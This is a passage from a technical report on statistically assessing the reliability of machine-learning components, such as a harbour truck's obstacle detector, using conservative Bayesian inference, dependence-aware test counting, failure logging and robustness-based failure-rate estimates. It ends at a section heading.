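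The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, gave an infinite interval for 85% of the hard-shift points, which amounts to abstaining. It abstained just as often with exact weights, so the cause was the small effective sample size, not poor estimation of the weights. Its coverage on the remaining points stayed near the target, except on the concrete data, where it was only 67%. The truck has to stop whenever the method abstains. Lawal and colleagues recommend reporting how often a method abstains alongside its coverage.

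### Shifts that no weighting repairs

Weights can't correct for operational inputs that never occur in the tests. If snow appears in the harbour and the developers never tested in snow, the weight on snowy inputs is infinite, and so are the largest-weight and chi-square bounds. The total variation bound stays finite because it assumes that the detector misses every obstacle in the new conditions.

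Concept shift, such as a decision to count tarpaulins as obstacles, doesn't affect the weights. If tarpaulins appear in 1% of scenes and the detector misses them, its failure rate rises by about one percentage point, but every weight stays at 1 and every distance between the input profiles stays at zero.

The general definition in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets a weight depend on the correct output as well as the input. But a tarpaulin labelled "obstacle" never occurs in the old test data, so its weight is infinite too.

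## Combining failure-free tests with partial prior knowledge

Suppose the harbour team wants to claim that an improved obstacle detector misses at most 0.1% of obstacles. The classical bound requires 2,995 failure-free encounters for 95% confidence, however good the team's reasons for trusting the detector beforehand. Bayesian updating can use those reasons, but it needs a prior, a probability distribution over every possible pfd. Few assessors can justify a complete prior, but they may be able to defend one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the pfd is at most 0.01%". Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) starts from such a statement and finds the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with it would give after the tests.

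### Why one statement is not a prior

The statement fixes how much probability lies on each side of 0.01%, but not how it is spread within each side, so infinitely many priors fit it. Suppose the detector passes 830 independent tests. An assessor who had spread the remaining 10% evenly between 0.01% and 100% would now be 99.99% confident that the pfd is at most 0.1%. An assessor who had instead put that 10% just above 0.1% would be 95% confident. The first assessor's doubt was mostly about very bad detectors, such as those that miss a third or half of all obstacles, and a few dozen tests are enough to rule those out.

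Assessors usually fill the gap by choosing a convenient family of curves, such as the Beta distributions, and fitting one to the statement. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) compare this with CBI for an assessor who is 75% confident that the pfd is at most 0.001% and wants 95% confidence that it is at most 0.01%. With their Beta curve, this takes about 1,200 failure-free tests. With CBI, which uses the least favourable prior that fits the same statement, it takes about 20,500. The difference comes entirely from the shape of the curve, for which the assessor had no evidence.

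The choice of prior distribution matters little when there are plenty of failures, because the data then outweigh the prior. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, point out that safety-critical systems have few or no failures, so any particular family of distributions is questionable.

### Deriving the worst prior

Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the pfd is at most ε, and let b be the larger value that the assessor wants to claim. If the pfd is q, the chance of n failure-free tests is (1 − q)^n. By Bayes' rule, the posterior confidence in the claim is

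A / (A + B)

Here A is the average of (1 − q)^n over the part of the prior at or below b, with each value of q weighted by its prior probability, and B is the same for the part above b. The confidence is lowest when A is as small as possible and B as large as possible. Since (1 − q)^n falls as q rises, two steps are enough to find the worst prior:

1. The probability θ has to lie somewhere between 0 and ε. It contributes least to A if all of it sits at ε.
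2. The remaining 1 − θ has to lie above ε. Any of it between ε and b would count in favour of the claim, so the worst prior puts all of it above b. There it contributes most to B if it is as close to b as possible.

The worst prior therefore has only two points, with θ at ε and 1 − θ just above b, and the posterior confidence is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Priors that fit the statement can come as close to this value as one likes, but none can go below it. Solving for n gives the number of failure-free tests that a target confidence c requires:

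n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − b)]

The table shows the result for a claim of 0.1% at 95% confidence.

| Prior confidence θ | ε = 0.01% | ε = 0.05% | ε = 0.09% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 | 1,494 | 7,466 | never |
| 70% | 2,329 | 4,192 | 20,952 | never |
| 50% | 3,270 | 5,885 | 29,417 | never |
| 10% | 5,710 | 10,276 | 51,368 | never |

With 90% prior confidence that the pfd is at least ten times lower than claimed, the team needs a little over a quarter of the classical 2,995 tests. With 50% it needs more than 2,995, and the two methods require the same number at about 56%. CBI can require more tests because its 95% is a posterior confidence, and an assessor who starts out doubtful needs more evidence to reach it.

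The last column follows from the formula. If ε equals b, the two powers cancel and the posterior confidence stays at θ for any n. The worst prior then divides its probability between a pfd of exactly 0.1% and one just above it, which no number of failure-free tests can distinguish. For a claim stricter than ε, the lowest confidence is zero, because the assessor has given no reason to believe that the pfd is below ε. To benefit from testing, the assessor needs some prior confidence that the pfd is well below the claimed value.

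The prior statement must also refer to the same operational profile as the tests. Suppose the team's 90% confidence in 0.01% came from experience with the developers' mix of conditions. Wet nights are five times as common in winter, so the same belief supports 90% confidence in only 0.05% for the winter mix, and the team needs 1,494 failure-free encounters drawn from that mix instead of 830. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and the record of failures is complete, and doubts about either can lower the confidence.

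### Road testing with and without a prior

A RAND Corporation study calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. Using the classical method, it found that 95% confidence requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, repeated the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) for a manufacturer that aims to be a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident before the test drives that the manufacturer has met this goal needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

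Even 69 million miles is a lot of driving before a vehicle goes into service, and 90% is a strong prior belief in a rate of roughly one fatality in nine billion miles. The saving in test miles depends on other evidence for that belief, which may be just as hard to get. Testing becomes feasible for less extreme claims, such as a claim of 0.1% with a goal of 0.01%. Zhao and colleagues mention vehicles for industrial or agricultural use in restricted areas, which would include a harbour truck.

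### One number for a wider safety case

Safety engineers often need a single figure for the chance that a component fails on the next demand, to use in a calculation for the whole plant or vehicle. That figure is the average of the assessor's distribution for the pfd. The problem arose in the early 1990s with the software protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The original requirement was a pfd of 0.01%, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported it with enough confidence. A review of the plant's safety case then gave more credit to a simpler hardware backup, so 0.1% was enough. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that, since people were reasonably confident in 0.01%, they could treat 0.1% as the true value.

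Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, introduced CBI to find out when such reasoning is sound. If an assessor has confidence 1 − x in a pfd of y, the worst prior before any tests assigns the remaining doubt x to a pfd of 1, meaning that the system always fails. The average pfd is then x + y − xy. To treat 0.1% as the true pfd because of a belief in 0.01%, the assessor would therefore need 99.91% confidence in that belief, which hardly anybody could justify.

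Tests change this quickly, because a system that always fails can't pass even one. An assessor who is 99% confident that the pfd is at most 0.05% has to use 1.05% before testing, but only 0.057% after 50 failure-free demands and 0.0504% after 1,000. However long the run, the figure never falls below 0.05% unless the assessor adds another belief. If the assessor also thinks there is a 50% chance that the software has no faults, the figure after 1,000 demands is 0.019%.

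Bishop and colleagues think an expert could reasonably hold such a belief about a simple program with a formal proof of correctness. They contrast it with the belief that a system is too complex to be correct but probably fails very rarely, which needs quite different evidence. An image detector is a system of this second kind.

### Why the worst prior depends on the question

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cover several of these calculations with one theorem. The assessor divides the possible pfds into any number of intervals and states a probability for each. Given these probabilities and the software's past successes and failures, the theorem gives the lowest probability that the software will handle its next m demands correctly, and the prior that produces this value.

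The worst prior always puts each interval's probability at a single point, the one closest to a critical pfd. If the software has not failed, this critical pfd is high enough to threaten the future demands but low enough that the software could plausibly have passed the tests. A search for the worst prior therefore has only a few points to check. As the assessor states probabilities for more and narrower intervals, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian updating with a full prior.

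The critical value depends on the number of tests and on what the assessor wants to know. Suppose again that the harbour team is 90% confident that the pfd is at most 0.01%, and that the detector has passed 830 tests. For all three questions in the table, the worst prior puts 90% of its probability at a pfd of 0.01%, but it puts the other 10% at a different pfd for each question.

| Question | Position of the other 10% | Worst-case answer |
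|---|---|---|
| How confident can the team be that the pfd is at most 0.1%? | Just above 0.1% | 95% |
| What is the chance of missing the next obstacle? | 0.135% | At most 0.015% |
| What is the chance of no misses in the next 1,000 encounters? | 0.092% | At least 88% |

The prior in the last row puts all its probability on pfds below 0.1%. If the team reused it for the question in the top row, it would be 100% confident in the claim, when the evidence supports only 95%. Zhao and colleagues warn that this kind of mistake always errs towards optimism, because no prior that fits the stated beliefs can give less confidence than the correct worst case. A safety case that makes several claims therefore needs a separate calculation for each.

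Salako and Muhammad also show how much an assessor can assume by choosing an ordinary-looking prior. The uniform prior, which treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely, is a popular choice for assessors who claim to know nothing. With it, 4,602 failure-free demands support 99% confidence that the next 46 will succeed. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to pfds below 0.0001%, between 0.0001% and 0.01%, and above 0.01%. Under the worst prior with those three probabilities, the same claim needs 46,861 failure-free demands. The uniform prior puts nearly all its probability on pfds so high that a short run of failure-free tests excludes them.

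### What one failure does

Suppose the detector passes 830 encounters, which raises the team's confidence to 95%, and then misses the next obstacle. Among pfds up to 0.01%, those closest to zero make a miss least likely, so the worst prior now has its 90% at the lowest pfd the assessor considers possible instead of at 0.01%. If that pfd is zero, a miss is impossible under that 90%, so the team's confidence drops to zero and later passes can't raise it.

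The assessor therefore needs a second statement, which is a lower limit on the pfd. With a limit of one in a million, the team's confidence falls from 95% to 2%. The total number of encounters needed to get back to 95%, counting the one with the miss, depends on the limit:

| Lowest pfd considered possible | Encounters needed with one miss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,405 |
| 1 in a million | 7,660 |
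| 1 in a billion | 14,557 |
| Zero | never enough |

The classical method needs about 4,740. An assessor who thinks the detector might be nearly perfect needs more evidence after a failure than one who doesn't, because the failure is more surprising to them. Autonomous vehicles show the same effect on a larger scale. To support a claim of 4.12 fatal events per billion miles after one fatality, Zhao and colleagues calculate that 3.88 billion miles are needed with CBI and 90% prior confidence, and 1.15 billion with a uniform prior. They set the lower limit at one fatal event in 10^15 miles because even a vehicle with perfect software can have a tyre burst on a motorway.

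A lower limit is easier to defend for a learned component than for a reactor protection system, because nobody expects a detector to be perfect. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* cites an evaluation of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets that found persistent errors. It also suggests estimating the smallest error rate that any classifier could achieve on the data. Such evidence supports a limit only if the task, sensors and operating conditions are similar enough to those of the system being assessed, and an assessor who isn't sure should choose a smaller value.

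Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that restarting the test count after a correction is less conservative than keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the correction changed nothing. Under the more conservative rule, with the uniform prior and the claim about the next 46 demands, one failure raises the total number of test demands required from 4,602 to 9,229. Even that rule may be too optimistic for a learned component, since retraining to fix one miss can cause others.

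### Where the prior confidence can come from

Developers usually have a target for ε, because they derive it from the safety requirements of the whole system and set it stricter than the value they need to claim. θ is harder to set. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of systems with similar development and verification that proved, after long service, to meet the target. The assessor then lowers that fraction to allow for doubts about the data. For conventional software, a large part of the evidence is verification against a written specification, which a learned detector lacks because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are obstacles.

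Other evidence includes independent tests, robustness measurements, records of how the developers collected and checked the training data, and experience with comparable detectors. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* recommends formal elicitation to turn this evidence into a probability. Experts might, for example, rate how surprised they would be by each of several possible test outcomes. This makes their judgement easier to examine, but it doesn't make weak evidence stronger.

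For the harbour detector, the evidence for 90% confidence in a miss rate of at most 0.01% looks weak. The original version missed 0.21% of obstacles in the developers' mix, so the new version would have to be about twenty times better. Tests could show this, but a classical 95% bound of 0.01% takes about 30,000 failure-free encounters, ten times as many as the team needs to establish the 0.1% claim directly. Any test results used to set θ can't also count towards n.

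The team might also base its prior on a trend, for example if each release of the detector has halved the miss rate. Zhao and colleagues argue against extrapolating trends in disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over from an autonomous vehicle. Some takeovers are unnecessary, and some dangerous situations go unnoticed. More importantly, a falling trend doesn't guarantee that the latest update, the one going into service, is an improvement. They accept that a trend could supply a prior if its past predictions had proved accurate at the confidence levels in question, but people have rarely checked this.

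Their preferred source is a second safety system that does not rely on machine learning. The truck could carry a laser scanner with a simple program that stops it when anything comes within a few metres. Engineers can verify such a program by conventional methods, which may justify a high θ. The claim then applies to the truck as a whole, because the scanner does not reduce the detector's own misses. The scanner's chance of success also depends on which situations the detector fails to handle, and those can change whenever the developers retrain the detector.

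### Is the result only an opinion?

θ is a judgement, so a supplier who wants fewer tests can state a higher value. At θ = 95% the formula requires no tests. If the team states 90% when its evidence justifies only 50%, it will stop after 830 tests and report 95% confidence, when the correct figure is 68%. Experts are also known to be poor at judging very small probabilities. CBI protects the assessor from unstated assumptions, but not from stated ones that are wrong.

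Anyone can see the assumption in CBI and dispute it. At Sizewell B, people treated confidence informally, and Bishop and colleagues note that it was unclear how confident the assessor had been in the 0.1% figure that was finally accepted. With CBI, a regulator who finds 90% confidence too high can enter 60% and see that the requirement rises from 830 tests to 2,820. With a fitted Beta curve, the regulator would have to argue about a shape that nobody chose for a reason.

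Critics may also find the worst prior absurd, since no real assessor believes that a pfd is either exactly 0.01% or just above 0.1%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* answers that assessors need not believe this. If the prior is consistent with everything they can justify, their evidence gives them no grounds for a higher confidence than it allows. Assessors who find that too pessimistic would need to justify a further statement about the pfd, which would rule out some of the priors.

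Assessors may not be able to defend a single value of θ either. Salako and Muhammad suggest replacing the exact probabilities with ranges in future work. For the harbour claim, a lower θ always lowers the posterior confidence, so the team can use the bottom of its range. If its experts put θ between 70% and 90%, it should plan for 2,329 failure-free tests.

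## Allowing for dependent tests and incomplete failure records

The 830 failure-free encounters that raise the harbour team's confidence from 90% to 95% count in full only if each encounter is an independent test and the log records every failure in enough detail. Operational data often meet neither condition, and missing either one can make a component look more reliable than the evidence supports.

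### What 2,000 video frames are worth

Consecutive video frames are nearly the same image, so each new frame adds little evidence. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they question people in groups. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies their solution to classifiers. The *design effect* is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate. For groups of m observations each, it is

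1 + (m − 1)·ρ

Here ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Suppose the harbour team has 2,000 frames, 50 from each of 40 drives, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the frames are equivalent to about 185 independent tests. Recording ten times as many frames on the same drives would raise that number only to about 198, but ten times as many drives would raise it to about 1,850. For this reason, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) states the limits of a clean test result in terms of approximately independent trials.

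For drives of unequal length, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* suggests using the average length, which works only if the lengths are similar. If half the drives have 10 frames and half have 90, the average is 50, but the true design effect is 17.2 and the frames are equivalent to only 116 independent tests.

ρ also depends on the quantity being estimated. In an experiment with documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that the same 1,000 rows were worth about 217 independent observations at the median of a score and about 621 at its 95th percentile. The harbour team therefore needs the correlation between the detector's misses, not the correlation between its scores. The team can't estimate that correlation from a run without misses, so it has to use an earlier version of the detector or assume a value.

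Even with a known correlation, the 185 is only an approximation. If the detector misses nothing in the 2,000 frames, the bound on its miss rate per frame depends on how misses would be spread across drives:

| Assumption about misses | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Independent in every frame | 0.15% |
| Miss rates vary smoothly between drives (a Beta distribution), ρ = 0.2 | 0.69% |
| A few drives have a miss rate of about 20% and the rest have none, ρ = 0.2 | 1.5% |
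| Approximation: 185 independent tests | 1.6% |
| The detector misses either every frame of a drive or none | 7.2% |

### Choosing a demand that matches the hazard

A single missed frame rarely causes a collision. *The missing link* (2021) describes a car that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle, estimates its speed wrongly and turns left in front of it. The hazard comes from a sequence of errors, but the perception component processes one frame at a time, so the safety argument needs to link errors in single frames explicitly to the hazard.

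Assuming independence in that link is dangerous. If a detector misses 2% of frames independently, the chance that a given frame starts a run of ten misses is about one in 10^17. If it still misses 2% of frames but each miss is followed by another 90% of the time, the chance is about 0.8%. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more.

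The harbour team treats a whole encounter as one demand, which deals with both problems at the level of frames. Encounters in the same shift are still not independent, because they share the same rain, lighting and dirt on the lens.

### Adding doubt about independence to the prior

An assessor may think that tests are probably independent without being certain. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include this doubt in conservative Bayesian inference. They use a model that Klotz published in 1973, with two unknowns: the pfd x, and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. The tests are independent if λ equals x. If λ is larger, failures cluster and so do successes, and if it is smaller, the outcomes tend to alternate. The chance of n tests without a failure is

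(1 − x) · [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n−1)

When λ is 1, the probability of passing all n tests is 1 − x, however large n is. The whole campaign is then equivalent to a single test, which a detector with a pfd of 0.1% passes 99.9% of the time.

Their theorem needs a complete prior for the pfd, plus the assessor's probabilities that the tests are positively and negatively dependent. In a follow-up paper, Salako and Zhao replace the complete prior with the single statement used earlier, a confidence θ that the pfd is at most ε. If φ is the prior probability of positive dependence, the lowest posterior confidence in a bound b after n failure-free tests is, to a close approximation,

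θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)^n + φ(1 − b)]

The worst prior puts all of φ on a pfd just above b with λ equal to 1, because an unreliable system is then most likely to produce a failure-free record. The final term, φ(1 − b), stays constant as testing continues, while the numerator shrinks. Confidence therefore rises at first, then falls towards zero. Doubt about negative dependence has almost no effect, because a long run without failures makes alternating outcomes unlikely.

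The formula gives the number of failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence in the harbour claim and in Salako and Zhao's earlier example, where an assessor who is 75% confident in 0.001% wants to claim 0.01%.

| Prior probability of positive dependence | Harbour claim | Salako and Zhao's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 830 | 20,500 |
| 1% | 1,010 | 24,400 |
| 2% | 1,310 | 33,200 |
| 3% | 2,130 | never |
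| 4% | never | never |

With 3% doubt, the harbour team reaches 95% confidence after 2,130 encounters and drops below it again after about 4,250. The effect on the bound can be even larger. For a system that has passed 100,000 tests, Salako and Zhao report that a 0.35% probability of positive dependence raises the 99% bound from 0.0047% to 10%. After that many passes, this doubt alone accounts for roughly all of the 1% that the assessor can allow.

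Passing more tests can lower confidence. Even a detector with a pfd of 0.01% should fail about five times in 50,000 encounters, so a clean record of that length suggests that something is wrong with the tests. Salako and Zhao mention unusually easy tests, a generator that never produces the inputs on which the system fails, and an oracle that misses failures. In the harbour, for example, the people labelling the images might start from the detector's own boxes and overlook the obstacles it missed.

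The one exception, which hardly applies to an image detector, is when the assessor thinks the software may have no faults. A clean run then never lowers confidence, although confidence may level off below the target.

A few failures can help, because they rule out perfect dependence. Confidence can then approach certainty, but this requires many more tests, and more still if the failures were consecutive. However, if the failures were isolated and the assessor's prior probability of positive dependence was at least θ, the worst-case confidence stays at zero no matter how long testing continues.

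Evidence against extreme dependence is therefore more useful than extra tests. If the harbour team could show that a failure is followed by another at most half the time, it would need only about 1,120 encounters even with 4% doubt. Spreading encounters over many shifts would support such a limit. To check the oracle, the team could insert known misses and count how many the labellers catch. The model links each test only to the one before it, so it can't fully represent a rainy shift that affects dozens of encounters.

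### When the log does not record the type of failure

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, by Salako and Muhammad, deals with incomplete failure records. Their example is a safety monitor in an autonomous vehicle, which checks each proposed action and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor's pfd is P + Q, where P is the probability of a false alarm per decision and Q is the probability of a missed danger. Some logs record that a failure occurred but not which of these two types it was.

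As before, the assessor has some prior confidence that the monitor meets its reliability target, and a lower limit on how reliable it can be. The limit can apply to P + Q or to P and Q separately. The two kinds of log and two kinds of limit give four cases, each with its own theorem. The worst prior again has two points. One is the monitor least likely to produce the log among those that meet the target, and the other is the monitor most likely to produce it among those that violate the claim.

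With no failures, all four assessors need the same number of decisions, because the chance of a clean run depends only on P + Q. After one failure they disagree. The harbour team's numbers show how, if its 0.1% claim now covers false alarms and misses together. Suppose the team sees a failure after 830 clean demands:

| What the log records | Lower limit in the prior | Total demands needed to regain 95% |
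|---|---|---|
| A failure of unknown type | One in a million for P + Q | 7,660 |
| A failure of unknown type | One in two million for each of P and Q | 7,660 |
| A false alarm | One in a million for P + Q | never |
| A false alarm | One in two million for each of P and Q | 9,270 |

An assessor who limits only the sum of the false-alarm and miss probabilities may have believed that good monitors never raise false alarms and that their rare failures are all misses. Under that belief, a single false alarm rules out every good monitor. Separate limits on the two probabilities exclude this belief, but setting them requires evidence about each type of failure.

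The gap between 7,660 and 9,270 is modest, but it can be much larger for stricter claims. Salako and Muhammad's vehicle example starts from 90% confidence in a pfd of about one in nine billion. After roughly 9 × 10^11 failure-free decisions and one failure, an assessor with the detailed log and separate limits needs about 10^13 more decisions. The assessors with the coarse log need about a thousandth as many.

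The worst prior is the worst only for the data used in the calculation, so it may not protect an assessor who has only the coarse log. For any one prior, the confidence after "one failure" is a weighted average of the confidence after a false alarm and the confidence after a miss. If a false alarm would reduce confidence to zero but a miss would not, the average stays above zero. The coarse calculation finds the lowest such average, which can be higher than the lowest confidence for one of the two types. The result is a correct inference from the coarse log, but it can overstate the confidence that the full record would support.

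To stay conservative, the assessor can calculate the worst-case confidence for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest. Two failures could be two false alarms, two misses, or one of each. The same problem can arise when a log omits operating conditions. Popov found that a conservative calculation that ignored a vehicle's operating modes was sometimes more optimistic than a Bayesian model that included them.

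### Finding out whether an intervention was necessary

To record the type of each failure, the assessor must know what the monitor should have done. If the monitor allowed an action, the assessor can usually tell from the events recorded afterwards whether the action was safe. This needs a rule fixed in advance, such as a minimum distance from other vehicles, and the rule must not depend on the monitor's own score.

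If the monitor intervened, it changed what happened next. When a truck brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. The assessor has to use data from before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Terrosi and colleagues did this in simulation by recording runs without the monitor and replaying them with it switched on. Schwall and colleagues simulated what autonomous vehicles on public roads would have done without the intervention, and in some cases also how other road users would have responded.

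The quality of the evidence depends on the type of failure. A false alarm is always an intervention, so its label depends on a simulated reconstruction, whereas a miss can often be seen directly unless a safety driver stepped in. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that such simulations depend on the model and that their theorems ignore errors in the labels. If the simulation wrongly classifies a few false alarms as justified interventions, the record shows fewer failures than occurred.

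### What to log

These results suggest what the harbour team should record from the first day of operation:

- Every decision by the detector or monitor, including uneventful ones, with the time and software version. A log of alarms alone can't show a miss.
- The synchronised sensor data from before each decision, so that someone can judge it later or simulate the alternative.
- The weather, lighting and speed, and an identifier for the drive or shift. The assessor needs these to select the conditions that a claim covers and to measure how strongly failures cluster.
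- The type of each failure, and whether its label came from observed events or from a reconstruction.
- The start and length of every run of missed frames, since the total number of misses doesn't show how long the truck was blind to an obstacle.

Full recording is demanding but has been done before. In the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a large American field trial of connected vehicles, researchers recorded vehicle and sensor data ten times a second with synchronised video. Analysts later classified the alerts as valid, false or missed.

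If the team can't store everything, it can keep all the alarms and a random sample of the other decisions, and record the sampling rate. With a 1% sample, each miss found would represent about a hundred misses. Finding no misses in the sample would be much weaker evidence than finding none in a full log, because any misses among the unsampled decisions would go unseen.

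## Using local robustness measurements in a reliability estimate

A logged image with a known label usually counts as one test. If the correct answer stays the same when the image changes slightly, the harbour team can also run the detector on thousands of altered copies without paying anyone to label them. The copies are too alike to count as independent tests, so they can't replace failure-free encounters. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* uses them to estimate the pmi. Its method measures how often a classifier fails in the neighbourhood of each input, then weights the results by how often such inputs occur in operation.

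### Cells with a single correct label

The copies need no labels only if a cell is too small to contain two classes. A dataset is *r-separated* if any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, where the distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel. A cell narrower than 2r therefore has one correct label, which is the label of any labelled image inside it. In 2020 Yang and colleagues found that r was three to seven times the size of the changes that robustness tests usually make in the common image collections they studied, so a cell can be larger than those changes and still contain only one class.

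Robustness tests usually check whether a model gives the same answer throughout a small region, so a classifier that labels every image "container" passes them all despite being useless. *Astuteness* is the share of inputs in a cell that the model labels correctly, and one minus the astuteness is the failure rate in that cell. The method needs this share, not just whether a failing input exists, because nearly every network fails on some input and a failure matters in proportion to its probability.

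### From cells to a failure rate

With only a few input dimensions, the method has four steps:

1. Divide the whole input space into cells narrower than the gap between classes.
2. Estimate the frequency p_i of each cell from the density of the operational data. Refitting that density to resampled data gives the variance of p_i.
3. Find the correct label of each cell, draw random inputs from the cell, and record the share q_i that the model gets wrong.
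4. Add up the products: pmi = Σ p_i·q_i.

If the errors in all these estimates are independent, the variance of the sum is

Σ [E(q_i)²·V(p_i) + E(p_i)²·V(q_i) + V(p_i)·V(q_i)]

where E is the estimated value and V its variance. The 97.5% upper bound is the estimated pmi plus 1.96 times the square root of this variance.

Suppose one wet-night cell in the harbour has an estimated frequency of 0.002%, with a standard deviation of 0.0005%, and the detector misses the obstacle in 50 of 1,000 altered copies. The cell adds 0.0001% to the overall miss rate, with a standard deviation of about 0.00003%. Three quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty in the frequency, so testing more copies would hardly reduce it.

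### The version for images

Images have far too many cells to test them all, so the method samples them. It compresses the logged images with an autoencoder, estimates the density of the codes, and rebuilds an image from each code. Around each rebuilt image it places a box that reaches a fixed distance in every direction, chosen to be smaller than r. It then draws k boxes at random, measures the failure rate q_i in each, and uses the densities as weights w_i:

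pmi ≈ Σ w_i·q_i / Σ w_i

variance ≈ [Σ w_i·q_i² / Σ w_i − pmi²] / (k − 1)

The variance accounts only for the choice of boxes, and it divides by k − 1 even if a few boxes hold most of the weight. An effective sample size would reflect the uncertainty better when the weights are uneven.

When failures inside a box are so rare that random copies never show one, the method uses *adaptive multilevel splitting*, which Webb and colleagues adapted to neural networks in 2019. It starts with 1,000 random copies and scores each by how close the model comes to a wrong answer. It keeps the worst 100 and makes small random changes to them until there are 1,000 copies again, all at least as close to failure as the 100th worst was. Each round multiplies the estimated failure rate by 0.1. If 300 of the 1,000 copies fail after four rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 3 in 100,000. This takes 5,000 copies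 in total, and the same number drawn at random would most likely have shown no failures.

For one handwritten digit, the method gave a failure rate of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. That figure assumes that inputs are spread evenly within the box and that the whole box has the same correct label. Nobody can justify either assumption to anything like that precision, so a small chance that one is wrong matters far more than the figure.

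Formal verification can prove that a model makes no mistake within a region, but usually only for regions smaller than the box. The paper suggests using the share of the box that the proof covers, which means counting the rest as failures. This works in two dimensions but not for images. If the proven region is 90% as wide as the box, it covers 81% of the box in two dimensions, but less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of it for a small colour photograph with 3,072 pixel values.

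### Estimates that disagree with the tests

The paper's first example comes from Siemens' *AI Dependability Assessment Student's Challenge*. An assessor chooses a region of the unit square and a probability distribution over the square, draws random points, and labels them red if they fall inside the region and green otherwise. The paper trains a classifier on such points and divides the square into 250 × 250 cells to bound the chance that the classifier mislabels the next point. Siemens wanted a synthetic task with a known result so that it could judge the answers.

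The table shows this example, two similar synthetic datasets and two image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits. Adversarial training means training on images altered to cause mistakes.

| Data | Test error | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.489% |
| Synthetic, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% |
| Synthetic, dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
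| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

In the Siemens example, the published 97.5% upper bound is 0.490%, less than a third of the test error. For the sparse dataset, the bound is 0.832%, about a tenth of the test error. If the test points come from the same distribution as the operational inputs, as the paper assumes, the test error directly estimates the pmi. Random variation is unlikely to explain the difference. With a pmi of 0.489%, even a test set of 500 points would have an error of 1.8% or more only about once in a thousand times.

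According to the paper, classifiers trained on such simple data are very robust, so their average failure rate within cells is lower than their test error. But a robust classifier can still be wrong, so the lower failure rate more likely comes from how the method labels cells.

### When the model labels its own cells

A cell that contains labelled data takes its label from that data. For a cell without labelled data, the method runs the model on random points in the cell and treats the most common answer as correct. If the model gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, the method records no failures there.

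Suppose the true border between red and green is a vertical line through the unit square, and the classifier has learned a parallel line 0.01 to the right. If all points are equally likely, the classifier is wrong 1% of the time. The strip between the lines is two and a half cells wide. If no labelled points fall in it, every cell there is labelled with the model's majority answer, and the method can find failures only in the column of cells that the learned line crosses. Those cells make up 0.4% of the square, and at most half of each can disagree with the majority, so the estimate is at most 0.2%, however far apart the lines are.

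The published results fit this explanation. The estimate is furthest below the test error where the data are sparse and closest where they are dense. Labelled points from the training set don't help much either, since the Siemens classifier gets only 0.05% of them wrong. Its mistakes are mostly at points it has not seen, where the method tends to rely on its vote.

The paper acknowledges that majority voting is a strong assumption if the model has regions where it does worse than guessing, and suggests asking people to label more data. The harbour team could draw 300 empty cells in proportion to their frequency and have someone check each label. If all 300 labels are right, the team can be 95% confident that at most 1% of operational inputs in empty cells have a wrong label.

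The Siemens example also violates the assumption that classes are separated by a minimum distance. Red and green meet at the edge of the assessor's region, where the paper reports that operational inputs are common. The data show a gap between the classes only because the number of points is limited. The gap shrinks as points are added, and in the dense dataset it is half as large as in the Siemens example. Real images of different objects may well be separated, but an assessor who estimates the gap from a sample will tend to overestimate it.

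### An apparent slip in the bound

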